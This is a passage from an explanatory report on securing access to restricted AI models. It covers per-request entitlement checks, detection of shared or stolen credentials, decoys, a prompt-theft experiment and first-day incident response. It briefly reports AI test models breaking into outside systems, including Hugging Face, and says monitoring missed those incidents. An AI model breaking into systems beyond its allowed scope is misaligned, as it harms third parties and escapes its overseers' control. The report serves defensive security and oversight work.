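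Of the three numbers in the blast-radius calculation, the daily token cap restricts evaluators most. Limiting them to one unreleased model hinders them little, since they can usually compare it with older models already on sale. An expiry date also hinders them little if it matches the length of the evaluation and the developer can extend it quickly. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods range from nothing before release to more than 20 working days. An evaluator with one model, 50 million tokens a day and 20 working days gets 1 billion tokens, which is just enough for ten full attempts on the simulated network and only about a quarter of what the loose account exposes.

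For evaluators, then, most of the protection has to come from controls that do not limit their work: named accounts, managed machines, network limits and logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend disabling accounts automatically, limiting each person's access to what their role requires, and recording who connected and what they did. Evaluators can also do some grey-box and white-box tests through a programming interface, without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues judge that such measures can "likely" contain the risks. They base this largely on practice in other industries, but the comparison is imperfect because an auditor who sees a bank's accounts cannot use them to attack a third company.

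*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors even more access, including to training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material would be protected by, for example, showing it to only part of the auditing team, at the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This makes copying harder, though it favours auditors who can afford to send people there. The paper also warns that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks as systems change. Auditors therefore need repeated access, and the developer should make renewal easy instead of leaving old accounts open.

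Protecting evaluators' access properly takes time from the developer's security staff, who may already be overworked. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using a common standard so that the parties do not negotiate every term from scratch. Most vendor staff do not need these arrangements. Someone grading a few dozen answers a day can work under tight limits without noticing them, so a developer can make tight limits the default and loosen them for evaluators who need more access.

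Outside auditors could also check the limits. Brundage and colleagues include information security among the subjects of an audit, and an auditor with the right access could compare the permissions on each vendor's account with the work in its contract. If an evaluator's permissions at Anthropic did reach Mythos Preview, an auditor making that comparison before April might have asked why.

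## What should be checked before each request reaches the model?

The limits on a vendor's account work only if some system applies them to every request. Engineers use the term "zero trust" for a design that does this for each resource. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard description in 2020, for government and company networks. It is engineering advice, not an experimental finding, but it suits a restricted model well.

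### Deciding and enforcing

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares an ordinary company network to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and are then all trusted inside the terminal. NIST recommends making this trusted area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to the things they protect. Airports do this by scanning boarding passes at each gate, so a passenger with a ticket to Lisbon who has passed security still cannot board the plane to Tokyo.

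NIST separates the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. For a restricted model, the gateway is the enforcement point. It sends the details of each request to a decision service, which checks them against the list of entitlements and returns a decision to allow or block the request. Several gateways can then use the same list. NIST also recommends that these components communicate on a network separate from ordinary traffic, so a contractor's prompts never reach the machine that holds the entitlements.

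The guide is less strict about timing. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions for each request, but one of its principles grants access for each session and allows for a check that may have happened only "sometime recently". A developer could follow that principle and check a contractor once in the morning. Checking every request to a restricted model adds little delay, though, because looking up an entitlement takes milliseconds and the model's answer takes seconds. The guide also requires that permission to use one resource not automatically give access to another, so each model has to count as a separate resource.

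### A sample policy

Suppose Dana is on the Larkfield team that tests Osprey's hacking skills. Her entitlement allows her to use Osprey on laptop 17, for Larkfield's project, for security testing, from 1 to 26 June. The policy below allows a request only if it matches every part of an entitlement like this one.

```
for each request:
    answer  = DENY

    person  = owner of the token, if the token is genuine and unexpired
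    device  = device named in the token, if its key signed this request
    project = vendor project named in the token
    purpose = purpose named in the token
    model   = exact model this request would reach
    today   = date on the gateway's own clock

    if none of these is missing:
        for each entitlement in the current list:
            if  entitlement.person  = person
            and entitlement.device  = device
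            and entitlement.project = project
            and entitlement.purpose = purpose
            and entitlement.model   = model
            and entitlement.first_day <= today <= entitlement.last_day:
                answer = ALLOW

    record the request, the answer and the reason
    if answer = ALLOW: send the request to the model
    otherwise:         reply "model not available"
```

The gateway refuses each request by default and allows it only if it completely matches an entitlement. If the decision service crashes during the check, the gateway still refuses the request. Entitlements may not contain blank fields or wildcards.

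All six details must match the same entitlement. Suppose Larkfield has 40 evaluators, each entitled to use one of five models. If the gateway checked the person against one list and the model against another, it would let every evaluator use all five models, allowing 200 combinations when the developer had approved only 40.

The model identifier in a request may be an alias such as "latest", which the developer can point at a new model without changing anyone's permissions. The policy therefore checks the model that the request would reach.

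Purpose is the weakest of the six because the gateway cannot detect why Dana is typing something. It can check only the purpose that the login service wrote into her token when she started work. This stops her from running security tests with a token issued for grading answers, and it gives investigators a recorded purpose to compare with her prompts.

The table shows how the policy handles Dana's normal work and three other requests. Kestrel is another unreleased model, which Dana has no permission to use, and Eli is her friend.

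| Request | Token's owner | Device's signature | Matching entitlement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for Osprey | Dana | Valid | Yes | Allow |
| Dana asks for Kestrel | Dana | Valid | None for this model | Deny |
| Eli asks for Osprey with a copy of Dana's token | Dana | Missing or wrong | Not looked up | Deny |
| Dana pastes Eli's prompt into her laptop | Dana | Valid | Yes | Allow |

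If Dana requests Kestrel, the model check blocks her request, even if she guessed the model's name correctly. Eli's request fails the device check because he doesn't have the private key stored in Dana's laptop.

The last request passes every check because it really comes from Dana's approved laptop, so no rule of this kind can stop it. Rose and colleagues recommend also looking at a user's recent history where possible. In their example, a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day sets off an alert by opening more than 100. A similar rule might catch Dana relaying prompts for several friends, though probably not an occasional one for Eli.

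History should only count against a request. NIST also describes systems that add up points and allow any request above a threshold, which would be dangerous here. Suppose a known person earns 30 points, a known device 30, a familiar network 20 and an entitlement 20, and the threshold is 75. Dana's request for Kestrel would score 80 and go through without any entitlement.

The sample policy fits a vendor's staff better than it fits customers. A developer can require Larkfield to use particular laptops, but it may not know which of a bank's engineers is sending a request. NIST also acknowledges that an organisation can impose few of its internal rules on customers. The bank could vouch for each engineer through a shared identity system, or the developer could bind the bank's key to one of its servers and leave the bank to control who uses it.

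### Every route to the model

Larkfield's staff may reach Osprey through a web portal. Checking access in the portal is useful because the portal can show Dana why she cannot open something. But if the portal forwards every request under its own key, which has broad access, the developer has to rely entirely on the portal's check. The portal should instead pass on Dana's own token, and the service that runs Osprey should check it again.

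That service should also refuse connections that have not come through an enforcement point. Rose and colleagues warn that a gateway in front of a group of resources may not protect each one individually, and may let people see resources they have no right to use. For organisations that use several clouds, they recommend an enforcement point at each service, and note that each cloud provider implements similar functions differently. A developer that sells Osprey through three clouds therefore has to translate its policy for each one and make sure that a cancelled entitlement is removed from all three.

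EM360Tech, a technology publication, argued after the April report that limited release works only if a developer governs every route to the model as seriously as the model. Knowing all the routes is difficult. Claude Mythos Preview had at least five by design: the company's own interface, the three cloud services, and the systems Anthropic's staff used. Anthropic wrote that it used the model heavily internally for coding, generating data and other tasks.

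The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes two failures that Anthropic disclosed on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026). Both happened on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

In the first, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons and stopped the system from recording the conversations they would have flagged. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not considered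 these platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, in February.

The second failure looks very much like the case Bloomberg reported. Someone outside the company tipped Anthropic off in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic found that a few people working for data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assignments, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

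The Next Web does not connect this with the Discord group, and some details differ. Bloomberg described one contractor with evaluation work and a guessed location, while Anthropic described several contractors and a key. But the month, the vendors, the two weeks and the use of other models match, so they are probably the same case. If so, Anthropic has confirmed the access, in a long document mostly about other risks. Fortune's statement on 23 April that the group still had access would then probably have been out of date, since Bloomberg presumably contacted Anthropic before publishing on the 21st.

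Anthropic's account also narrows down what went wrong. If the key belonged to the contractors' own project, it should not have given access to Mythos Preview, and the model check in the sample policy would have blocked it. If it belonged to an employee or internal tool allowed to use the model, the device check would have stopped the contractors, unless the flaw also let them send requests from the approved machine.

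The first failure suggests that switching off safeguards should also need its own entitlement, because the same weights can be offered as quite different products. According to rud.is (2026), a personal blog that analysed the August report, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking filters and Mythos 5 was available only by invitation. An entitlement should specify the safeguards as well as the model. Otherwise, someone approved for a filtered version may reach a less filtered one through a changed setting.

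### New models and refusals

Under the sample policy, nobody, including the developer's own staff, can use a new model until someone adds an entitlement for them. Teams will find this annoying, but the developer can make it easier by letting a project leader approve named colleagues within minutes. It should not copy the previous model's list, because any mistakes in that list would carry over to the new model.

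Refusals should also not reveal whether a model exists. If Dana asks for Kestrel, which exists, and then for "Kestral", which doesn't, she should get the same message and error code after about the same delay. Otherwise she can try names until one produces a different refusal. The sample policy sends the same message in both cases, but it may refuse "Kestral" faster because it searches the entitlements only when the model exists. The gateway can hide the difference by sending every refusal a fixed time after the request arrives.

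This is harder on honest users who mistype a name. The refusal can include a reference number that support staff can use to find the real reason in the log. Any menu should show Dana only the models she is allowed to use, in line with NIST's advice to restrict what people can see as well as what they can open.

### Testing the refusals

Developers have to check deliberately whether any customer has too much access, because nobody complains about having it. They constantly test whether customers can use what they have paid for, since customers do complain when they can't.

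A simple automated test uses artificial accounts with known permissions. With 5 accounts, 8 models and 7 routes there are 280 combinations, and trying one a second takes under five minutes. Most should be refused, but some should succeed, because otherwise a broken gateway that refused everybody would pass. The test should also send one valid request and six copies of it, each with a single detail wrong, such as an expired date or another project's token. If any copy gets an answer, the gateway isn't checking the detail that was changed.

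The people who write the expected answers should work from contracts and assignments. If they copy the entitlement list, the test will show only that the gateway applies the list, and will miss any errors in it. The test should run daily and after every software change, because an administrator can change a permission without touching the code.

According to Bloomberg's source, the Discord group got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so developers should do a separate check for release day. Before switching on a new model, the developer should try every route to the model with an account that lacks permission, then try again once the model is running. It should find the routes by looking at which machines connect to the model's servers, since an internal diagram may leave out a forgotten test tool.

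Rose and colleagues expect a new system to wrongly refuse some people who should get in at first. If this happens on release day, someone will be tempted to loosen the rules to stop the complaints. The developer can find these errors before release by placing a harmless public model behind Osprey's rules and asking the approved testers to log in.

Permissions also accumulate. If each of Larkfield's 40 evaluators gets one new permission a month and nobody removes any, the vendor has 480 after a year, when it may need only 40. Expiry dates help, but a busy manager may renew the whole list with one click. A monthly job that deletes every permission unused for 30 days would remove most of the excess, though some evaluators would ask for permissions to be restored. eSecurity Planet recommends regular audits of permissions and just-in-time access, in which a contractor receives permission when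 a task begins and loses it when the task ends.

### What an auditor should ask for

An outside auditor should start with the entitlement list for a date the auditor chooses and compare it with the contracts in force that day. The auditor also needs the inventory of routes, an explanation of how the developer compiled it, the results of the refusal tests (including the failures) and the history of changes to the rules. Every exception should have a record of who approved it and when it ended.

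Documents alone are not enough, so the auditor should also get an ordinary account without permission for the restricted model and use it to try routes chosen without notice.

Another good test is to compare the gateways' logs with the model servers' records. If the servers processed 10 billion tokens in a day and the gateways logged only 9.6 billion, the other 400 million may have arrived by a route that nobody was checking. Something harmless, such as automatic health checks, could explain some of the gap, but the developer should be able to say what it was.

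Logs are more convincing if the developer can't rewrite them unnoticed. Ganesan proposes that each record contain a fingerprint of the previous record, so that changing or deleting an old record breaks the chain of fingerprints, and that an outside service keep copies of the latest fingerprint. An administrator could still switch recording off, but this would leave a visible gap. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

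Anthropic shared some private evidence with METR for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. It supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see. An audit of access controls would probably have the same problem, so the auditor should state which conclusions rest on private records and which on its own tests.

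In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress again asked Anthropic for evidence beyond the transcripts of the models that broke into outside systems during tests. They also complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

### How the checks fail

If every request needs approval from a decision service, all work can stop when that service fails. Suppose it fails overnight, and an engineer restores access by setting the gateway to allow everything. This may be reasonable for Heron, which anyone can buy, but the gateway should keep refusing requests for Osprey, even if the evaluators lose a night's work. Running copies of the decision service in several places, as Rose and colleagues suggest, makes such failures less frequent. If someone needs emergency access, a second person should approve it for one named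 user and one model, and it should end automatically after a few hours.

To save time, a gateway may cache an access decision instead of checking again for each request. If it caches the decision for 15 minutes, a thief can keep using Osprey for up to 15 minutes after the developer cancels the entitlement. At seven requests a second, the average rate in one of the thefts that Wiz traced, that allows up to 6,300 more requests, compared with 210 if the gateway caches the decision for 30 seconds. The developer can also send cancellations to every gateway at once, and Ganesan's design goes further by destroying the affected keys when the identity service reports a cancellation. Caching Dana's permission without recording which model it covers is a worse mistake, because her approved request for Osprey would then give her access to Kestrel too.

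The decision service is an attractive target because anyone who can edit the entitlement list can give themselves access through every gateway. Rose and colleagues warn about intruders and about administrators who make unapproved changes or mistakes, and recommend logging and auditing every change. The developer can also require two people to sign each entitlement with keys stored outside the decision service, and have the model service verify both signatures. An intruder who controlled only the decision service could then block legitimate users but could not forge an entitlement. An intruder who also controlled the model service could skip the signature check.

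### What developers have published

Anthropic has published more about protecting model weights than about deciding who may send requests. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards it was introducing, listed security measures against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state groups. They included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, controls on the software that staff computers may run, formal procedures for changes, and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. These measures would hinder a thief trying to copy a huge file, but they might not affect a contractor sending short prompts.

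Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists access controls among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. The company's August disclosure indicates that those controls did not cover every route. Anthropic wrote then that finding the missing filters made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. It has also tightened its rules for outside partners, who must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

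The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures in their own safeguards. As a result, Anthropic looks worse than companies that may have had similar failures but did not disclose them. No leading developer, including Anthropic, appears to have published the rule its gateways apply to restricted models, the routes that rule covers, the default for a new model or the results of any refusal tests.

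A developer could say that it checks access to each model separately on every route, and how often it tests this, without revealing any addresses. Keeping the full list of routes secret is sensible, since it would help intruders. The general methods are already public. For a draft practice guide, NIST (2024) worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero-trust systems from commercially available technology, and described each in technical detail so that others could copy it.

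## How is such access noticed, and what should be done first?

According to Bloomberg's source, the Discord group had been using Claude Mythos Preview for 14 days when the story appeared. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's monitoring detected the group in that time. The company's August risk report describes what is probably the same case, in which the warning came from outside the company and Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes. Even an instant response would have shortened the 14-day exposure by less than half a per cent, so almost all the room for improvement was in detection.

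Anthropic's monitoring did better in October, when a start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to break into some of its business systems through flaws in other companies' software. Anthropic said it had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off the access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. This is Anthropic's own account, and it may have flagged only a small part of the activity. Cathedral's agents were probably also easier to notice because they were going through salary data and internal messages, whereas the Discord group reportedly asked a model to make simple websites.

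### Why a content filter misses the wrong person

AI developers use filters that scan prompts and answers and flag dangerous content, such as a request for a working exploit. Bloomberg's source said the group avoided cybersecurity prompts partly to escape detection. That would have worked against such a filter, because a request for a simple website is harmless whoever sends it, and the text of a prompt doesn't show whether the sender is authorised to use the model.

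For example, a contractor named Dana might test the hacking skills of a restricted model called Osprey, which involves sending it alarming prompts all day. If her friend Eli borrowed her login and asked for a web page about his band, a content filter would flag her authorised prompts but miss his unauthorised one.

Harmless prompts can be a sign of trouble. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that asked models on the internet some 27,000 times how many states are in the United States. They were looking for models that answered without a login. The security company GreyNoise said the question also helps to tell models apart, since they handle it differently. A filter wouldn't block the question, but thousands of repeats from strangers show that someone is searching for exposed models.

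### Signals of a misused identity

To find the wrong person, a developer has to look at who is sending requests, from where and to which model.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First call to a model outside the person's assignment | Someone has found a way round the entitlements | A new assignment that nobody has recorded |
| A run of different refused model names | Someone is guessing | A faulty script |
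| Two sessions active at once | Two people share the login | A laptop left running at the office |
| An unfamiliar device or network | A thief has copied the credential | A replacement laptop, or travel |
| Unusual volume | Resale, copying or several users | A large test run |

A call to an unassigned model is the most useful of these signals. If the gateway refuses the call, the developer learns that someone is trying. If the model answers, the access check has failed and the alert is urgent. The developer should compare successful calls with the entitlement list. Comparing them with each account's past behaviour works badly on release day, when the Discord group reportedly started, because every approved customer is also calling the new model for the first time.

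The number of different names refused matters more than the total number of refusals, since an outdated script will keep repeating one wrong name. Suppose an attacker has 12 candidate names, as in the earlier example of a leaked naming scheme, and the developer sets an alert for the fifth different name refused in a day. The attacker still has a 5 in 12 chance (42%) of finding the model before the alert goes off. Several people could also split the guesses, so the developer should count different refused names across the whole vendor as well as for each account.

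Monitoring the volume of use works well for detecting resold access but poorly for detecting a few friends sharing it. Thieves also tend to use stolen access lightly at first. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published one of its own keys to Amazon's cloud service and monitored its use. Intruders tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Before that, they had checked which models were available and requested access to them. They used nine types of request, most of which normally come from Amazon's web console and rarely from a program. An alert on those request types could have given a real victim weeks of warning. Amazon pointed out that Permiso had ignored good security practice on purpose.

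Changes to an account's settings should also trigger an alert. Help Net Security reported that in several break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigated, the attackers turned on AI services that the victim had switched off. A company that uses no AI models has no reason to watch its AI bill, so the changed setting may be the only early sign.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer has 2,000 vendor accounts and people are sharing 4 of them. A detector that looks for unfamiliar devices flags 90% of the shared accounts and, by mistake, 1% of the others. On average it flags

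4 × 0.9 = 3.6 shared accounts and 1,996 × 0.01 ≈ 20 innocent ones.

About 15% of the alerts are correct, even though the detector is good, because innocent accounts outnumber shared ones by 499 to 1 and a small error rate among so many accounts produces most of the alerts. If the detector runs every day and each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the team spends almost six hours a day on alerts, mostly for innocent users with new laptops. Teams with that workload start closing alerts without reading them.

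The developer can wait for a second signal, such as two sessions at once. If this has the same error rates and is independent of the first, both signals together flag

3.6 × 0.9 = 3.24 shared accounts and 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 innocent ones,

and about 94% of the alerts are right. The developer pays for this by catching 81% of the shared accounts where one signal caught 90%.

The two signals are independent if an innocent account that sets off the first is no more likely than other innocent accounts to set off the second. That is doubtful here, because a contractor who gets a new laptop and leaves the old one logged in sets off both, as does one who travels with a tablet while a test runs at home. If 30% of the innocent accounts with an unfamiliar device also had two sessions, there would be 6 false alerts and 3.24 correct ones, so only 35% of alerts would be correct. Signals with different causes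 make a better pair, such as an unfamiliar device and guesses at model names, since getting a new laptop doesn't lead anyone to guess model names.

Account sharing can also fail to trigger either signal. For example, if Eli controls Dana's laptop remotely while she is at lunch, the gateway records one familiar device and one session.

### Decoy names and planted keys

A decoy is something no honest user has a reason to touch. The developer might name a nonexistent model Goshawk, following its usual naming format, and leave the name out of every menu and document. The gateway refuses any request for Goshawk with its usual message and alerts the security team.

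If 3 of the attacker's 12 candidate names are decoys and one is the real model, an attacker who tries them in random order has a 3 in 4 chance of hitting a decoy before the real model. Decoy alerts are also much more reliable, because honest users almost never request a decoy. If one innocent account in 10,000 ever did so, the 2,000 accounts would produce an average of 0.2 false alerts. Even if only one of the four shared accounts triggered a decoy, 83% of the alerts would be correct.

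A planted credential, known as a canary token, works the same way. It looks like a real key but opens nothing of value, and any attempt to use it sends an alert. The developer can put a different token in each vendor's files, so that an alert also identifies whose files have leaked. SoylentNews' *Tourists Give Themselves Away by Looking Up. So Do Most Network Intruders* quotes Thinkst, a company that makes such tokens, on the choice between catching a break-in during its first week and learning about it from CNN. It also quotes Shubham Shah, a professional tester, who says canary tokens have made him hesitate to use any credentials he finds, so decoys may slow down even intruders who never touch one.

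Where the developer puts decoys affects how useful their alerts are. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an experiment in which researchers set up deliberately weak relay services, which pass requests on to AI models, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. These services drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. A decoy on the open internet will attract general scanning like this, so an alert from it is weak evidence about any particular vendor. A decoy inside a vendor's evaluation tool should go months without an alert, so somebody will probably check when one comes.

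Decoys can only catch people who go looking, so they would miss Eli if Dana forwarded his prompts to a model she already uses.

### Two million baited prompts

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, ran the largest known test of planted credentials in AI services. Between July and November 2026 he sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links, passwords and keys, then watched for anyone who tried to use them. Each secret went to one provider in one request (UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*). If someone used it, Moore knew which request they had read and where he had sent it. To test resellers, he sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people tried to use.

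Dragos published the results on 19 November. Intruders had been inside at least three companies that run AI models for others, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief took a couple of hundred planted Amazon keys, which Moore had sent during a few short periods in late October. The thief had copied every request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the copying happened where requests first arrive. The thief tested some keys within hours, then made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services, including attempts to add new users and so keep access.

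Other leaks did not require a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI models offered the lowest prices, switched on ordinary request logging and read what customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand. An unnamed Chinese laboratory's software opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. One link appeared in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Moore sent it.

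OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them. It also stopped offering 125 endpoints for requests that must not be stored, some only as a precaution, and is adopting Moore's method for its own checks (Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*). Neither company has named the three providers.

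The experiment is strong evidence that somebody read the prompts whose secrets were later used, because the secrets could not have been learned anywhere else. Its evidence on other points is much weaker. A thief who reads a key and ignores it leaves no trace, so three breached providers is a minimum. An opened link shows that software handled the text, but not whether the software's owner wanted it for training, safety checks or something else. Moore believes the thieves also copied real customers' requests, which is very likely but is an inference. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Moore was also studying the theft of prompts, and nothing in the coverage concerns a restricted model, but his method carries over. In a few months, it found breaches that three companies' own monitoring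 had missed.

### Logging against no retention

Many customers do not want their prompts stored at all. Banks and hospitals put confidential material in them, and Moore's results suggest they are right to worry about who keeps copies. Under zero data retention, the developer's systems analyse prompts and answers, then discard them.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that thefts of customers' credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It added that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it is not enough. Anthropic had therefore kept customers' data for 30 days, starting with its model Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the model on those terms. Willing (2026),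 in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the September announcement as a retreat under pressure from them.

Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of this traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and send any alerts to the customer. No one at Anthropic reads them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers had zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without this monitoring. In August, OpenAI had announced a rival scheme called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts or answers.

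The design seems sensible for a bank, which knows better than Anthropic whether one of its engineers has changed laptops. But the bank now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, and the base-rate example suggests how much of the staff's time false alarms could take. Keeping the records in the customer's cloud account is also risky, because thieves often get at AI models by breaking into that account, and a thief with enough rights could delete the evidence. The customer should keep the records in a separate account, where the staff and programs using the model cannot change them.

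The conflict is smaller than it looks for the signals discussed here, because detecting them doesn't require the prompt. To notice two sessions or an unassigned model, the developer needs only the account, device, network address, time, model and number of tokens. It could keep these details for a year and discard the text at once. The details are still sensitive because they show who was working on what and when, but they are far less sensitive than a bank's code. The developer would need the text later, to find out what the intruder did.

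Keeping logs for 30 days may also be too short. In Permiso's test, the heavy use began after about 40 days, and by then a 30-day log would no longer have included the first visits.

None of this should delay logging the prompts of a vendor's staff. Larkfield, the vendor Dana works for, tests Osprey with prompts written for the developer, so they contain no customer's secrets. The developer can keep every prompt for as long as the contract allows, provided it tells the staff. The April access reportedly ran through a vendor environment, where zero retention for customers would have been irrelevant.

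### The first day

Suppose someone writes to the developer at nine in the morning, attaching a screenshot of Osprey running in what looks like Larkfield's evaluation tool.

The developer should first preserve the logs, because some later steps can destroy them. Deleting an account may delete its session history, and a system that discards records after 30 days loses another day of possible evidence every day. An engineer can switch off automatic deletion and start copying the logs to storage that neither Larkfield nor the intruder can edit. The developer should also ask Larkfield to preserve its own logs. This should take minutes, and the next step must not wait for a large copy to finish. At the pace of the Jet Night theft, about 17 requests a second, a ten-minute delay allows more than 10,000 further requests.

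Next the developer closes Larkfield's route to Osprey. Nobody knows yet which account the strangers are using, or whether they are using several. Blocking only the most likely one may leave others open and warn the people using them. Closing the route cuts off every account. Larkfield's honest testers lose a day of work on Osprey, but they can continue working on Heron, which is public. Investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected to learn more about who it is, but this is too risky with a restricted model because its next answer might be a working exploit that nobody can take back.

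Once Osprey is out of reach, the developer should cancel the credentials, both keys and sessions. Changing Dana's password does not necessarily end an open session, and a thief with a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. Intruders also create their own credentials. In the break-ins Google studied, some created hidden accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The developer therefore has to list every key and account created since the first suspicious request and cancel any that nobody can explain.

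The developer should then check every other model those accounts could reach, since the Discord group could reportedly use several unreleased ones. It can compare what the accounts were permitted to open with what the logs show they opened, and try each model from a test account with the same permissions to see whether the unauthorised access still works. The damage may extend to other companies. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that a single LiteLLM proxy can hold keys for every model provider it serves, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If Larkfield uses such a tool, those providers need a warning the same day. Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers can work out whom else it has to notify.

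Investigators now have time to reconstruct what the strangers did. They need the full list of requests and answers, and they have to separate Dana's own work from everyone else's by device, time and subject. They should talk to her before accusing her, because a thief may have copied her session. If any answer contains a working exploit, they should tell the affected software's maker at once.

There may be too much material for investigators to read by hand. At one minute each, the 75,000 prompts in Permiso's test would take one person 31 working weeks. Investigators can use an AI model to sort them, but should arrange this in advance. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face had to use its own AI agents because the safeguards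 on commercially hosted models blocked the attack material.

Finally, the developer restores access one named person at a time, because switching Larkfield's account back on would also restore any forgotten logins and shared passwords. Each tester should confirm who they are, get a new credential on an approved device, and receive an entitlement to Osprey only if their current assignment needs it. At ten minutes a person, Larkfield's 40 evaluators would take less than seven hours. None of them should return before the developer has found the fault and checked that the gateway now refuses the request that got through. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic similarly switched off the affected software and restored it only after its makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*.

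### Why a new address is no remedy

Giving Osprey a new address is quick, but it will stop the strangers' requests only for a while. If the gateway failed to check whether Larkfield's accounts were entitled to use Osprey, it will fail to check at the new address too, and people who worked out one name can work out the next. If the strangers are using a valid entitlement through Dana's login, they may not have to guess, because they will see the new name wherever she does. Every approved customer will also have to change its software.

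Once the access check works and approved customers have moved to a new name, the developer can keep the old name as a decoy. Any request for it from an account that never had permission is worth investigating.

### What "no evidence" means

After a break-in, companies often say they have found no evidence of harm. On 22 April, for example, Anthropic said it had found no sign that the reported activity had affected its systems. Such a statement can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that they had hardly any records to search.

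Thieves had used the accounts of Permiso's clients to run AI models. None of the clients had switched on full logging, and Amazon's default logs left out prompts and answers, so the clients couldn't see what the thieves had done, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). Any of them could truthfully have said it had no evidence of illegal content. When Permiso planted its own key with logging on, it found that some of the use involved sexual role-play about children.

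How much the statement should reassure anyone depends on the chance that a search would have found the harm. Suppose investigators think at the start that there is a 50% chance that an intruder obtained a working exploit. They search the logs and find none. If the logs contain 95% of the intruder's requests, the chance falls to about 5%. If they contain only 40%, it falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

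A company may also lack evidence of an incident because nobody has looked for it. Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems (Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). The review found three incidents, the earliest from April. Before it, Anthropic could truthfully have said it had no evidence of any. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a fourth in September, so the July count was incomplete.

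A useful statement would give the period searched, the share of requests for which the company has the full text, and who did the searching. Hugging Face came fairly close to this in July. It published a timeline and identified the five datasets whose contents the intruder had read before saying it had no evidence of tampering with anything else customers use. Anthropic has not said whether the vendor environment in the April case recorded prompts. In the Cathedral case, its spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. Those flaws were in other companies' software, so the assurance depends partly on the quality of those companies' logs.

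## Is this a crime, and does it have to be reported?

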